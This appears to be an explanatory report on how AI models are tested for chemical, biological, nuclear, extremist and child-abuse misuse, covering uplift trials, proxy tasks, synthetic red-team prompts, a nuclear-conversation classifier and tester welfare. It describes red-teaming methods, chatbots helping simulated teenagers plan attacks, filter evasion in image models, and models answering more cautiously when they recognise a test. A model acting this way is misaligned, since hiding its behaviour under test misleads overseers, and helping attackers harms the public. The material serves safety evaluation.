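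The effect of AI looks much larger on tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used eight sets of tasks, including several of the SecureBio tests. Over two months, ten people without a science background answered questions, using AI on some tasks and only the internet on others. Another 47 people, who had studied science and could program, did longer computing tasks, and each person worked under only one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

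Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as high. The figure of "4.16× more accurate" in the paper's summary (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with and without AI. On the virology test, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277, above the experts' 0.222. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.492 alone, while novices with AI averaged 0.253. More skilful users might therefore have gained more from AI than these participants did, but only ten people answered the question sets, so it is hard to generalise.

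Trials of both kinds depend on keeping AI away from the comparison group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that search engines now build AI into their results and that participants can use a chatbot after hours, either of which would make the measured uplift too small. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices and network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using such tools occasionally.

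Some developers have skipped the harmless stand-in and had people plan attacks on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights in which 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with and without an unreleased model. Experts marked the plans without knowing which had AI help. The study counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the marking scale, both for people who planned from scratch with the model and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. Only the radiological plans met that standard, and Amazon says it strengthened the model's safeguards and retested it before release. Biological plans showed the least uplift, although experts judged the model's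 instruction to be at expert level in 19% of the biological plans written with its help.

Reflection AI's trial with 20 people was less informative. Participants who used Kimi K3, a competing model, averaged 6.6 points, and those who used Reflection AI's Beam averaged 0.4. But 17 of the 20 scored zero, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. The company concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The trial cannot support that conclusion because it had no group working without a model.

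### From the stand-in to the weapon

A developer who says that a model is safe because it did not help with a harmless task is relying on an argument with several parts. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how to make such arguments explicit. Their example is cyberattacks, but its structure carries over. The developer replaces a claim about the real task with a claim about the test, and the replacement is sound only if certain side-claims are true. For biology and chemistry there are four:

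- The harmless task and the dangerous one need the same skills.
- They are about equally hard.
- The model would help as readily with the dangerous one.
- The steps left out of the test do not decide whether an attack succeeds.

The claim about shared skills is weakest for question sets. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, according to a study that Bengio and colleagues cite. Yet in Hong's trial, novices who could use o3 and other models were no more likely to finish than the comparison group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because watching someone work with cells teaches things that a written answer does not. Defenders of proxies can reply that this counts against written tests but supports laboratory ones, where participants use the instruments and techniques an attacker would need.

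Vaccaro and colleagues want a proxy task to do more than resemble the dangerous one. They propose describing tasks along several dimensions, calculating how far apart any two are, and trusting a proxy only once it predicts performance on similar tasks, for example by explaining more than a quarter of the variation in people's results. This would screen out bad proxies, but researchers can't include the dangerous task in the check, so they always have to extrapolate to it from the similar tasks.

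It also matters whose skills the stand-in represents. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that developers routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated. A trial with novices reveals little about a trained chemist who wants to move into biology. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to make that kind of move.

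It is hard to establish that a harmless task is as difficult as the dangerous one it replaces, because even specialists misjudge how hard the harmless task is. Before Hong's trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The Los Alamos task had the opposite problem. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that it was too easy for people without AI, though staff had helped anyone who got stuck. If experts cannot predict how novices will do at a harmless task they can watch, there is little reason to trust their judgement that the task is as hard as making a weapon.

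Researchers can partly address this problem by trying tasks out beforehand and scoring partial progress. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest making an easy task harder with short deadlines, missing materials or mislabelled samples. These measures make a trial more likely to detect uplift if there is any, but experts still have to judge whether the stand-in is as hard as the weapons task.

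A model may also help with harmless bacteria but refuse to discuss dangerous ones. Reflection AI gave its 13 open-weight models 398 high-risk biological requests that they ought to refuse. One model refused 77.1% of them, Beam refused 64.6%, a third refused 61.3%, and the other ten each refused 35.9% or less. For the few models that usually refuse, results on a harmless task may overstate the help an attacker would get.

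It is better to measure a model's ability and its safeguards separately, and to assume that the model will cooperate fully only where tests show that its safeguards fail. The usual argument for always assuming full cooperation is that attackers will find ways round refusals. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with safeguards. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because the figure would include participants who never met a safeguard, and models seldom refuse questions that look like ordinary biology.

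Besides refusals, gaps in a model's training data might make it worse at the dangerous task. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data. If the filter worked, the model would know less about weapons but remain good at everyday biology, and a harmless proxy would not show the change. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a similar model whose biology data it had not cut back, and found little difference in their biology scores. But most of OpenAI's biology tests were harmless proxies, so the comparison does not show how much dangerous knowledge the filter removed.

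The argument is easiest to attack on the steps left out. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without being noticed. Their participants also did the tasks separately rather than as parts of one project. A real attempt succeeds only if every stage does. For example, if AI raises a novice's chance of getting through the laboratory work from 5% to 15%, and the chance of managing everything else is 1%, the chance of overall success rises from 0.05% to 0.15%.

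The best reply is that the absolute risk in that sum still triples, although it stays small, so a trial that covers only one stage can measure the relative increase. This works only if the omitted stages are possible at all and AI doesn't affect them. If AI also helps an attacker find suppliers or plan the work, the true increase is larger than the trial measures. Planning exercises like Amazon's cover more of these stages, but nobody carries out the plans, so experts have to estimate the chances of success.

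### Errors in both directions

People often assume that a harmless test overstates the danger, because real weapons work is harder. This is true when the test leaves out buying materials, setting up a laboratory or producing larger quantities. For example, a developer who treated success at growing cells as success at making a weapon would greatly overstate the danger.

A proxy can also understate the danger by leaving out work that the model is unusually good at. In one of the computer-based tasks used by Zhang and colleagues, the organisers gave every participant the scientific paper on which the task was based, so nobody had to search the literature, which a model does quickly. AI showed no benefit on that task (the AI group scored 0.534 and the internet group 0.582), though it had helped on all seven of the other sets. Zhang and colleagues think that handing out the paper explains the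 result, but they had also mistakenly left a required section out of the instructions to participants, so the cause is uncertain.

Both trials also understate how much AI can now help novices, because the participants used models from 2025 and many had little practice in getting good answers out of them. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The assisted novices in Zhang's trial averaged 0.413 on the pathogen test. By November 2026, every open-weight model that Reflection AI tested scored higher than that on its own.

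Chemistry has had less attention than biology, as Bengio and colleagues note, so errors there are harder to detect. Reflection AI's own published testing for chemical weapons consists of the 2024 multiple-choice questions. The company relied on these and an outside evaluation to rate Beam's effect on chemical risk as limited, although it acknowledged that the questions do not measure whether a model can help with a multi-step task.

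### Why a refusing model scores near zero

Most scoring systems count a refusal as a wrong answer. If a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the rest right, its score is *a* × (1 − *r*). On World-Class Biology, Beam refused 4.9% of the questions and got 39.8% of the rest right, so it scored 37.9%. Refusals lowered that score only slightly, but when *r* is close to 1, the score is close to zero however much the model knows.

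A model that refuses to answer can score low even if it knows the subject. When OpenAI tested the public version of gpt-oss on long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the model scored 0.0 because it would not answer. The expert baseline was about 20%. OpenAI then trained a version that refused almost nothing and gave it further training in biology, after which it scored above the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the end of the refusals and partly to greater ability.

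Leaving refusals out of the calculation is a partial remedy, because it assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. Those questions are likely to be the most dangerous ones. Two models may also refuse different questions, so their corrected scores would come from different tests. Multiple-choice questions can be scored in a way that prevents refusals. For the 2024 chemistry questions, Reflection AI compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the four answer letters instead of asking it to write an answer, so the model had no opportunity to refuse. This method cannot be used for long written answers or laboratory trials.

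Testers therefore want a helpful-only version like the one Anthropic used, despite the danger if it leaks. OpenAI did not release the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) of its modified gpt-oss, and it described the training only in outline. This gives limited protection when the original model is public, because a skilled group with enough computing power could do similar training. A company that keeps its models on its own servers can prevent outsiders from doing this, provided nobody steals the unrestricted copy.

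Harmless proxies reduce the need for an unrestricted copy of the model, because models seldom refuse them. In OpenAI's four main biology tests, the public version of gpt-oss refused often only in the one about creating threats. Testers are more likely to need an unrestricted model as a test gets closer to real weapons work.

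## Synthetic prompts and simulated conversations

Synthetic test data is prompts, conversations or documents that people or models make up for a test, so that testers don't have to take them from real users, real attackers or secret files. Testers can use it to keep the dangerous subject and invent the person who asks about it, whereas using a harmless proxy changes the task.

### Personas, variations and machine-written dialogue

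In the simplest method, a person writes prompts in character. Ofcom gives a fictional example in which a social media service tests a chatbot for content that promotes eating disorders. The red team invents one child who comes across such content while reading about exercise and celebrities, and another who already has an eating disorder and uses code words to find such content. If both children typed the same question, the same reply could be harmless to the first but dangerous to the second. Inventing the children also protects privacy, because the team does not have to reuse real children's messages.

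Writing prompts by hand is slow. Anthropic once took eight months to collect nearly 40,000 from 324 crowdworkers. Testers therefore often write a few examples and have a language model produce variations, as Ofcom's fictional team does to get 10,000 prompts. Filling in blanks in templates is cruder but even faster. The industry group MLCommons used templates to make the 43,090 test items in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024). The imaginary users in that benchmark were typical, malicious or vulnerable. Generating variations also helps protect secrets, because an agency with classified files only has to release a few examples that it has checked.

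In fully simulated conversations, a model also plays the user. Testers do this to cover more scenarios and to spare people from acting out hours of unpleasant conversation. *Beyond manual red teaming* (Clarke, 2026) describes ARES, a system that the British AI firm Faculty built with SecureBio to test for biological risks. An expert chooses a topic, and the software writes opening questions, plays a malicious user over several turns and rates each conversation on criteria such as accuracy, detail and the tested model's willingness to help. It then uses the openings that led to the highest ratings to write the next batch. The expert can take over a conversation at any point.

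Seven SecureBio biologists tried ARES and an ordinary chat window on two open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B. They generated hundreds of conversations with ARES and a median of five per session by hand, though some of the manual conversations ran to 50 messages. Risk scores were generally higher with ARES, and the scores for willingness rose most consistently. Much of the increase could come from the number of attempts. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 2% of conversations, a tester who holds five has about a 10% chance of seeing one, while a tester who holds 300 is almost certain to, even though the model is equally dangerous in both cases.

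The biologists had mixed confidence in the automatic ratings and still preferred to work by hand when a question needed subtle judgement. Clarke also leaves open whether the method works on models with strong safeguards. ARES reduces experts' exposure because they don't have to write the conversations, but somebody still has to read the worst ones.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier that labels conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects as concerning or benign. This was difficult because much of the agency's knowledge of what a weapon-maker would need to ask is classified, and Anthropic had to protect the privacy of the users whose conversations it had.

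After a year of testing Claude, the agency drew up a list of risk indicators that distinguish possible weapons work from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they used it to build a classifier. Anthropic then generated concerning and benign test prompts from the agency's examples. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts and that Anthropic invented them to protect users' privacy.

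Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked the labels against the correct answers. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. This lets an expert mark a label as wrong without revealing the secret that makes it wrong, though enough corrections would still reveal roughly where the agency draws the line between labels.

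The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It passed the other 5.2% of concerning prompts as benign, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* notes.

These percentages imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so the overall error rate of 3.8% equals the 5.2% miss rate on harmful prompts multiplied by the harmful share of the set. That share is therefore 0.038 / 0.052. In a set of 300, about 219 prompts would have been harmful and 81 benign.

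With only 81 benign prompts, a run without false positives could still be consistent with a true false positive rate of about 3.7% (3/81). This estimate uses the statistical "rule of three", under which an event that never occurs in *n* independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

Such a rate would matter a great deal if dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 real nuclear-themed conversations is concerning and that the classifier wrongly flags 3.7% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, the result would be:

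| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Benign | 3,696 | 96,204 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 3,791 flags, about 2.5%, would be correct. The true false-positive rate may be far lower, but a test of this size can't show that. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 1,050 benign conversations. To show that by the same rule, Anthropic would have needed to test roughly 3,200 benign prompts with no errors. Questions about reactors and radiotherapy contain no secrets, so a benign set of that size would have been fairly easy to make.

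The calculation also assumes that the invented prompts resemble real ones, but some real conversations were different. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic, it flagged conversations that only discussed news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that are hard to capture in synthetic data.

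Anthropic nevertheless reports that the classifier works well in use, though it gives no error rates for real traffic. Its main example is that the classifier caught concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. This is a fair blind test, but it only shows how the classifier responds to people who write like testers. How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. Even the 2.5% in the illustration might be tolerable if a flag only triggers a second check, but if it cut off the conversation, thousands of students and engineers would lose help for every hundred suspicious users.

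### Simulating recruiters, sympathisers and the curious

Extremists often change their vocabulary on purpose, so no list of indicators of extremism stays accurate for long. The terms physicists use for reactors, by contrast, change slowly and are much the same everywhere.

The expert also has to decide what kind of user to imitate, extremist or not. As a recruiter, the expert asks the model to produce something, such as a post aimed at lonely teenagers, and judges the text. As a sympathiser, the expert seeks agreement over several turns, because the danger is that the model gradually goes along with a grievance. A curious user, such as a pupil asking what a slogan means, should get a straight answer, so a refusal counts as a failure.

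Models can play both sides of a simulated conversation. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), one copy of a small Llama model played an influencer and another played the target. The researchers built the targets from social and psychological details in the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans. The influencer first had to find a belief that mattered to the target. The researchers also asked the target about a related belief, to see whether a change in one spread to the other. Survey data gives a wider range of characters than a tester would probably invent, and no volunteer has to be subjected to the persuasion. But the target is a model playing a role, and a real person of the same age, faith and opinions might be much harder to persuade.

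Coded language is difficult to invent because insiders use harmless-looking words, numbers and jokes, then drop them once moderators learn what they mean. A model may also give a safe answer only because it did not understand the code. The safety firm ActiveFence therefore scored refusals separately from replies that showed the model had not recognised the prompt. It argued that a more capable model might later understand the same prompt and comply.

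In 2024, Ofcom described a test of six models for which ActiveFence's experts wrote more than 20,000 prompts. The prompts were in English, Spanish, Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian, Filipino and Thai, and native speakers with local knowledge wrote or translated them. To test for hate speech in Bengali, they used the phrasing of Bangladeshi Muslim nationalists hostile to Hindus, which a translator would be unlikely to produce from a general English prompt about religious hatred. The test covered child exploitation, hate speech, self-harm and misinformation but not terrorism, so it is only indirect evidence about terrorist content. If the prompts were spread evenly, there would be only about 700 for each subject in each language.

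Straight translation is cheaper. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), Singapore's AI Safety Institute and its partners abroad translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages to test models' safeguards. The models that graded the replies disagreed substantially with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Tests in less common languages can therefore go wrong both when someone translates the prompt and when a model grades the reply.

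The line between propaganda and scholarship is even harder to build into a test. A historian who wants a summary of a manifesto and a recruiter who wants a short version to hand out may send exactly the same prompt, and the same summary would serve both. Few real recruiters would announce their purpose, so test prompts that state it would not represent most real cases.

In *XGUARD*, Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues (2025) tried to separate lawful dissent from extremism by grading replies instead of prompts. Their scale assigns 0 to a refusal, 1 to ambiguous content, 2 to passive sympathy, 3 to explicit propaganda and 4 to help with recruitment or attacks. They treat replies up to level 2 as possible lawful dissent, and acknowledge that others would draw the line elsewhere.

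The 3,840 prompts combine four formats, three subjects, five kinds of speaker, four purposes and two other variables. The first four variables give 240 combinations, each of which appears in 16 versions. A model that fails one version will probably fail many of the others, so the set contains much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

### What chatbots told invented extremists

XGUARD's prompts drew extremist content from Gemma, a small Google model, 97.3% of the time, and from Llama 3 only 3.2% of the time. Many of the replies from Gemma and DeepSeek were at levels 2 and 3, on either side of the free-speech line, so a high rate does not mean that a model mostly wrote propaganda. Llama 3, which had the best score, also served as the detector of extremist content, so it helped to judge its own replies. Abishethvarman and colleagues retrained five of the models to give safer replies,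 but three became worse, and Llama 2's rate rose from 57.7% to 94.5%.

Later studies tested commercial chatbots using more detailed characters. Researchers for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that worked with CNN, opened accounts as 13-year-old boys. They tested ten chatbots in 18 scenarios in November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The scenarios included school shootings, assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. The researchers also added racist, antisemitic or misogynist cues so that a chatbot could recognise the danger in a request that looked innocent by itself.

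The security association ASIS International reported that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Claude was the only one that consistently discouraged the user, in 76% of its responses. These figures do not measure uplift. The persona was essential to the study because many of the same answers would have been unobjectionable without the cues.

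For its AI Index (ADL, 2026), the American Anti-Defamation League imitated ordinary users instead of attackers in more than 25,000 chats, testing how well six models recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist ideas. JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem* reports that the chats took place between August and October 2025 and included single questions, longer conversations, summaries of documents and images. Claude did best, but all six models had gaps. A model could fail by missing a conspiracy theory, even if it didn't help anyone act on it. ADL also expected models to recognise anti-Zionist tropes. People disagree about where criticism of Zionism becomes prejudice, so the scores partly reflect where ADL draws that line.

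The broadest recent test of terrorist misuse is Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (July 2026). The organisation tested 27 models and judged that around a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable uplift. Open models with their safety controls removed complied with almost every request. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026) adds that the test used almost 2,500 single prompts, which Tech Against Terrorism based on terrorists' actual behaviour. This makes the prompts more credible than ones written from a template. But the test had no comparison group, so "uplift" is the testers' judgement of the responses.

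*Guardrails Under Test*, an account of the pilot run, also distinguishes a model's ability from its safeguards. A weak model with no safeguards and a strong model with good ones might produce the same share of harmful answers, but they would need different fixes.

Tests that use single questions also miss what happens when a user keeps talking. In February 2026, testers at the safety firm Alice played a lone individual interested in CBRN weapons and explosives, using only conversation and persuasion. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, published the findings as a warning to developers. Radicalisation is slower, and single questions are even less suited to testing how models handle it. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark for such conversations that the group is developing with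 the Christchurch Call Foundation.

### Testing the parts of an illegal image

AI-generated child abuse images are illegal even when the user requesting them is simulated, so some testers check for this ability indirectly. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) describes their method. They test separately whether a model can produce adult sexual content, including content that depicts a particular person, and whether it can produce photorealistic or other depictions of children.

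Thorn uses these results to assess how likely a model is to combine the two components. Image models can often combine things they learned separately, an ability called compositional generalisation. According to Thorn, a model that readily produces both components and is good at combining concepts in general "may" have a high propensity to produce abuse images. Mithani reports the inference more firmly, as if the two components were enough, but Thorn's version also requires measuring how well the model combines concepts, which testers can do with harmless subjects.

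*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results of the experiment Redmiles had described in preliminary form, which used an image of a child wearing glasses as a stand-in for an illegal image. The researchers compared more than 20 automatic methods of finding children in training images, trained models on the filtered images and had people judge the output.

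Filtering made the task harder, but at most 12 prompts were enough to succeed with high probability. If "high probability" means 95% and attempts are independent, 12 attempts correspond to a success rate of about 22% per prompt. The children in the images looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Further training on pictures of children removed most of the remaining protection.

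This supports Thorn's claim that models combine what they have learned. It also shows that a model that seldom draws children when asked is not necessarily safe, because an offender can keep trying or retrain it. Testers should therefore report how often each component appears, not just whether it can appear. Glasses are an imperfect substitute because children often wear them in ordinary photographs, and some of the images that the filter missed may have shown children wearing glasses. Nobody can lawfully check whether the illegal combination is equally easy to produce.

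Component testing leaves out the safeguards. A general image model that can draw children at a birthday party and is allowed to draw adult nudity has both components, even if its filters would block every attempt to combine them. A harmless picture of a child in glasses doesn't set off those filters, so it can't test them. A developer could run the prompt filter without the image generator to see which requests it stops. But Kale, Portnoff and colleagues warn in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that red teamers' prompts may not match how offenders behave, and that no public benchmark exists for checking such detectors.

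The severity of this gap depends on how the developer releases the model. If the model stays on the company's servers, the filters may be the main protection, and component tests don't cover them. With an open-weight model, users can remove the filters, so the model's underlying abilities matter most and component tests are much more informative.

The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance, warns in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) that even a lawful test may produce illegal material that nobody asked for, and advises companies to settle their reporting procedures beforehand. The alliance has written a standard form for telling the authorities that an image came from a test and that there is no suspect or victim of the usual kind.

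*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents a newer method for checking whether somebody has specialised an image model for abuse material, without generating any images. Zewe explains in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* that auditors could use it to find open models that offenders have adapted. It would help a website that hosts thousands of models, but a developer with a new general-purpose model has a different problem, because nobody has specialised that model yet.

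### Objections to invented data

The most common complaint about synthetic sets is that their prompts are more clear-cut than what real users write, as the false alarms over Middle East news illustrate. Developers can partly fix this by having nuclear engineers, historians and journalists write the benign prompts, since a bad classifier would flag these people. They can also invent new examples based on each mistake in real use, without copying what the user wrote. This second method doesn't work for mistakes nobody has noticed, and developers are less likely to learn about a missed attacker than about a wrongly flagged student, who can complain.

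Clarke observes that models sometimes recognise evaluation-style prompts and answer more cautiously, which would make them look safer than they are. Longer dialogue may help, provided the simulated user sounds like a person.

Another objection is that synthetic prompts reflect the habits of the model that writes them. A generator with strong safeguards may refuse to write the harmful half of a test set, or write it so mildly that the test becomes easy. A generator without strong safeguards may still repeat the same few plots and phrases. ARES could reinforce such habits because it builds on the openings that its own rater scored highly. If the rater scores technical-sounding language too highly, later rounds will contain more of it.

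*Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of research on harmful content, concludes that machine-written attacks now exceed human ones in both success rate and diversity. This is good evidence that machines find more weaknesses, but weaker evidence that their prompts resemble what people type, because prompts that no one would ever write can still be successful and diverse. Unrealistic prompts are acceptable for finding weaknesses to fix, but a developer who wants to estimate how often real users will get harmful answers needs realistic ones, and should have experts check a sample of both the prompts and the ratings. Using unrelated models to write the prompts and rate the answers also makes a shared blind spot less likely.

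Synthetic data can be as dangerous as the data it replaces, because realistic prompts show an attacker what to ask and a machine-written dialogue may also contain the answers. For this reason, Abishethvarman and colleagues allow their prompts to be used only for research. *Evaluation without Generation* leaves out details that would help people find the abusive models it studied.

Real data would carry the same risk and also expose real users, so the objection is a reason to guard synthetic sets rather than avoid them. Synthetic sets are also easier to replace after a leak, because a developer can discard the leaked prompts and generate new ones from the same indicators, as long as the indicators themselves have stayed secret.

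## Restricting exposure to senior and specially trained staff

Somebody usually has to read the model's replies, even when the prompts are invented. An organisation might give this work only to senior or specially trained staff for three reasons: other people may misjudge the material, a smaller group contains fewer people who could leak it, and the material may harm whoever sees it. Each reason favours different people, so a manager who treats the reasons as one may choose a team that addresses none of the three concerns well.

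### Who should handle the material

Untrained people often disagree about what a test has found. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic checked the results of an early project in which crowdworkers attacked its models. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated how far the attack had succeeded. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was 0.32 on a five-point scale with the attacker's own rating included. It rose to 0.55, still only fair, when the researchers left out the attacker's rating and reduced the ratings to yes or no. The project deliberately left "harmful" undefined, and a definition might have improved agreement. But a definition would not help a layperson tell whether instructions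 for a bomb would work, and Ganguli and colleagues were not sure that their workers could judge such answers.

Good testers are not always senior or knowledgeable about AI. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, offered outside hackers rewards for getting forbidden images out of its AI features. Ofcom quotes a member of Snap's safety team who was surprised that many of the hackers knew little about AI but beat the filters through creativity and persistence. A junior employee who grew up speaking a dialect may recognise an insult in it that a department head would miss.

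Sensitive material is easier to contain when only a small number of people with a good record have access to it. Vetting or a security clearance can help to identify such people, but their expertise matters little for containment. The number has to include everyone with access, even those who never test anything, such as the engineer who maintains the server where the transcripts are stored.

Choosing testers who know what they are agreeing to and can stop without penalty helps protect them, but it may exclude some of the best judges. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), a study of people who work with harmful content, quotes a tester who wanted a team with varied backgrounds but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about one's own group can have a long-term effect. Similarly, a survivor of abuse might spot grooming sooner than other testers, but it could still be wrong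 to ask them to do this work.

### How team size affects the risk of a leak

Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 0.5% chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody in a group of *n* people leaks that year is 0.995ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| People with access | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Expected number of leakers |
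|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| 50 | 22% | 0.25 |
| 200 | 63% | 1 |

A group of 200 is plausible. Ofcom reports that Meta hired 350 people to red-team its Llama 2 model, though not everyone on a team that size needs to see the same files. The risk of a leak grows with time as well as with the number of people. Ten people who keep their access for five years also have a 22% chance of at least one leak, and people who leave the team still remember what they saw.

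The table is based on the assumption that people leak independently, but several may leak together because a resentful group resigns at once or the same fraudulent email deceives them. If each person's risk stays at 0.5%, this makes a year with at least one leak less likely than the table shows, but a leak is more likely to involve several people.

Cutting staff does not reduce the risk from any computer system they share. Suppose that a shared server has a 2% yearly chance of a breach. Halving a team from ten to five cuts the risk its members pose from 4.9% to 2.5%, but the total risk falls only from 6.8% to 4.4%, and no reduction in staff can bring it below 2%. Once a team is small, securing the server may therefore reduce the risk more than removing another person.

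The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak and that every leak is equally serious. Senior staff may be more trustworthy than average, but they probably see more of the material. If ten people each see a whole file, the expected amount leaked in a year is 5% of the file (10 × 0.5%). If 200 people each see a twentieth of it, the expected amount is the same, ignoring overlaps, but leaks are far more frequent. Dividing the file is therefore safer if an attacker needs all of it, as with a long laboratory protocol, but riskier if any fragment is enough, as with a list of prompts that each defeat a model's safeguards.

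### What testers report

For the AURA study, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people in the summer of 2023, interviewed 22 and discussed their findings with 14 in workshops. The participants moderated online content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and many did more than one of these jobs. Only nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did any red teaming.

Survey respondents reported fairly mild problems on average. They rated their sleep 3.46 out of 5, between fair and good, and nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare. Sleep was worse among people who spent more hours a week with the content (a correlation of 0.357, or about 13% of the variation in sleep) and among those who worked longer without a break (0.430, or about 18%). A single survey cannot show that the exposure caused the poor sleep. It also misses people who had already left because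 of the work, who may have been the worst affected.

The averages give little information about testers in particular. The nine red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week with the content, whereas 61% of all respondents spent 30 to 40. Red teaming was not yet an established full-time profession, so a tester who now does it all week may have a harder time than they did.

One tester said in an interview that they had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers used language, then bring that language back to the team. Survey respondents also described effects outside work. One could no longer watch television programmes involving severe violence or crimes against children, and others went over past decisions at home and felt guilty about them.

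Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers seemed much happier. Ganguli and colleagues asked the people who reviewed other workers' attacks to rate ten feelings from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very), and received 49 responses from 15 people. The average was 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 each for "ashamed", "nervous" and "afraid", compared with 1.73 for "attentive". Some reviewers wrote that the tasks were fun. Unhappy reviewers may have kept quiet because the survey was optional and came from the researchers who paid them, although the researchers removed names from the responses. The survey did not cover the far larger group who wrote the attacks, but Ganguli and colleagues say those workers enjoyed the task too.

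The two studies are compatible because they covered different kinds of work. Anthropic's reviewers read only text, from models much weaker than today's, and could skip any conversation they disliked. Some people in the AURA study dealt with explicit sexual content, child endangerment and violence as their regular job.

In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) found worse conditions when they interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support, and testers relied on one another or endured the work. One felt partly to blame for colleagues' suffering. The strain was greatest for people who handled images and video, especially those who had to label graphic or pornographic material. A company should look for these problems, but interviews with 17 people recruited through social networks and referrals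 can't show how common they are.

### Provoking harm instead of reviewing it

Unlike content moderators, who judge what other people have posted, testers have to think of something terrible and get a model to produce it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), an essay by Microsoft researchers, quotes one red-teamer's suggested motto, "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." It describes how a tester may take on the persona of someone like a sex trafficker or a terrorist, invent a plan that this person might follow, and then judge what the model produces.

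Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at attacking a model, the worse they could feel about having made it produce something harmful. They call this moral injury, the distress that comes from acting against one's own moral code or failing to prevent something that violates it. Moderators can suffer it too, but they did not request the material they review.

The finding comes from interviews, so it is unclear how many testers feel this way. When Zhang and colleagues presented their list of 11 problems at the workshops, moral injury was among the three that participants were least inclined to endorse as accurate. This is weak evidence against moral injury among testers, because only one of the 14 participants identified as an AI tester, and the others mostly moderated, labelled or managed content that someone else had made.

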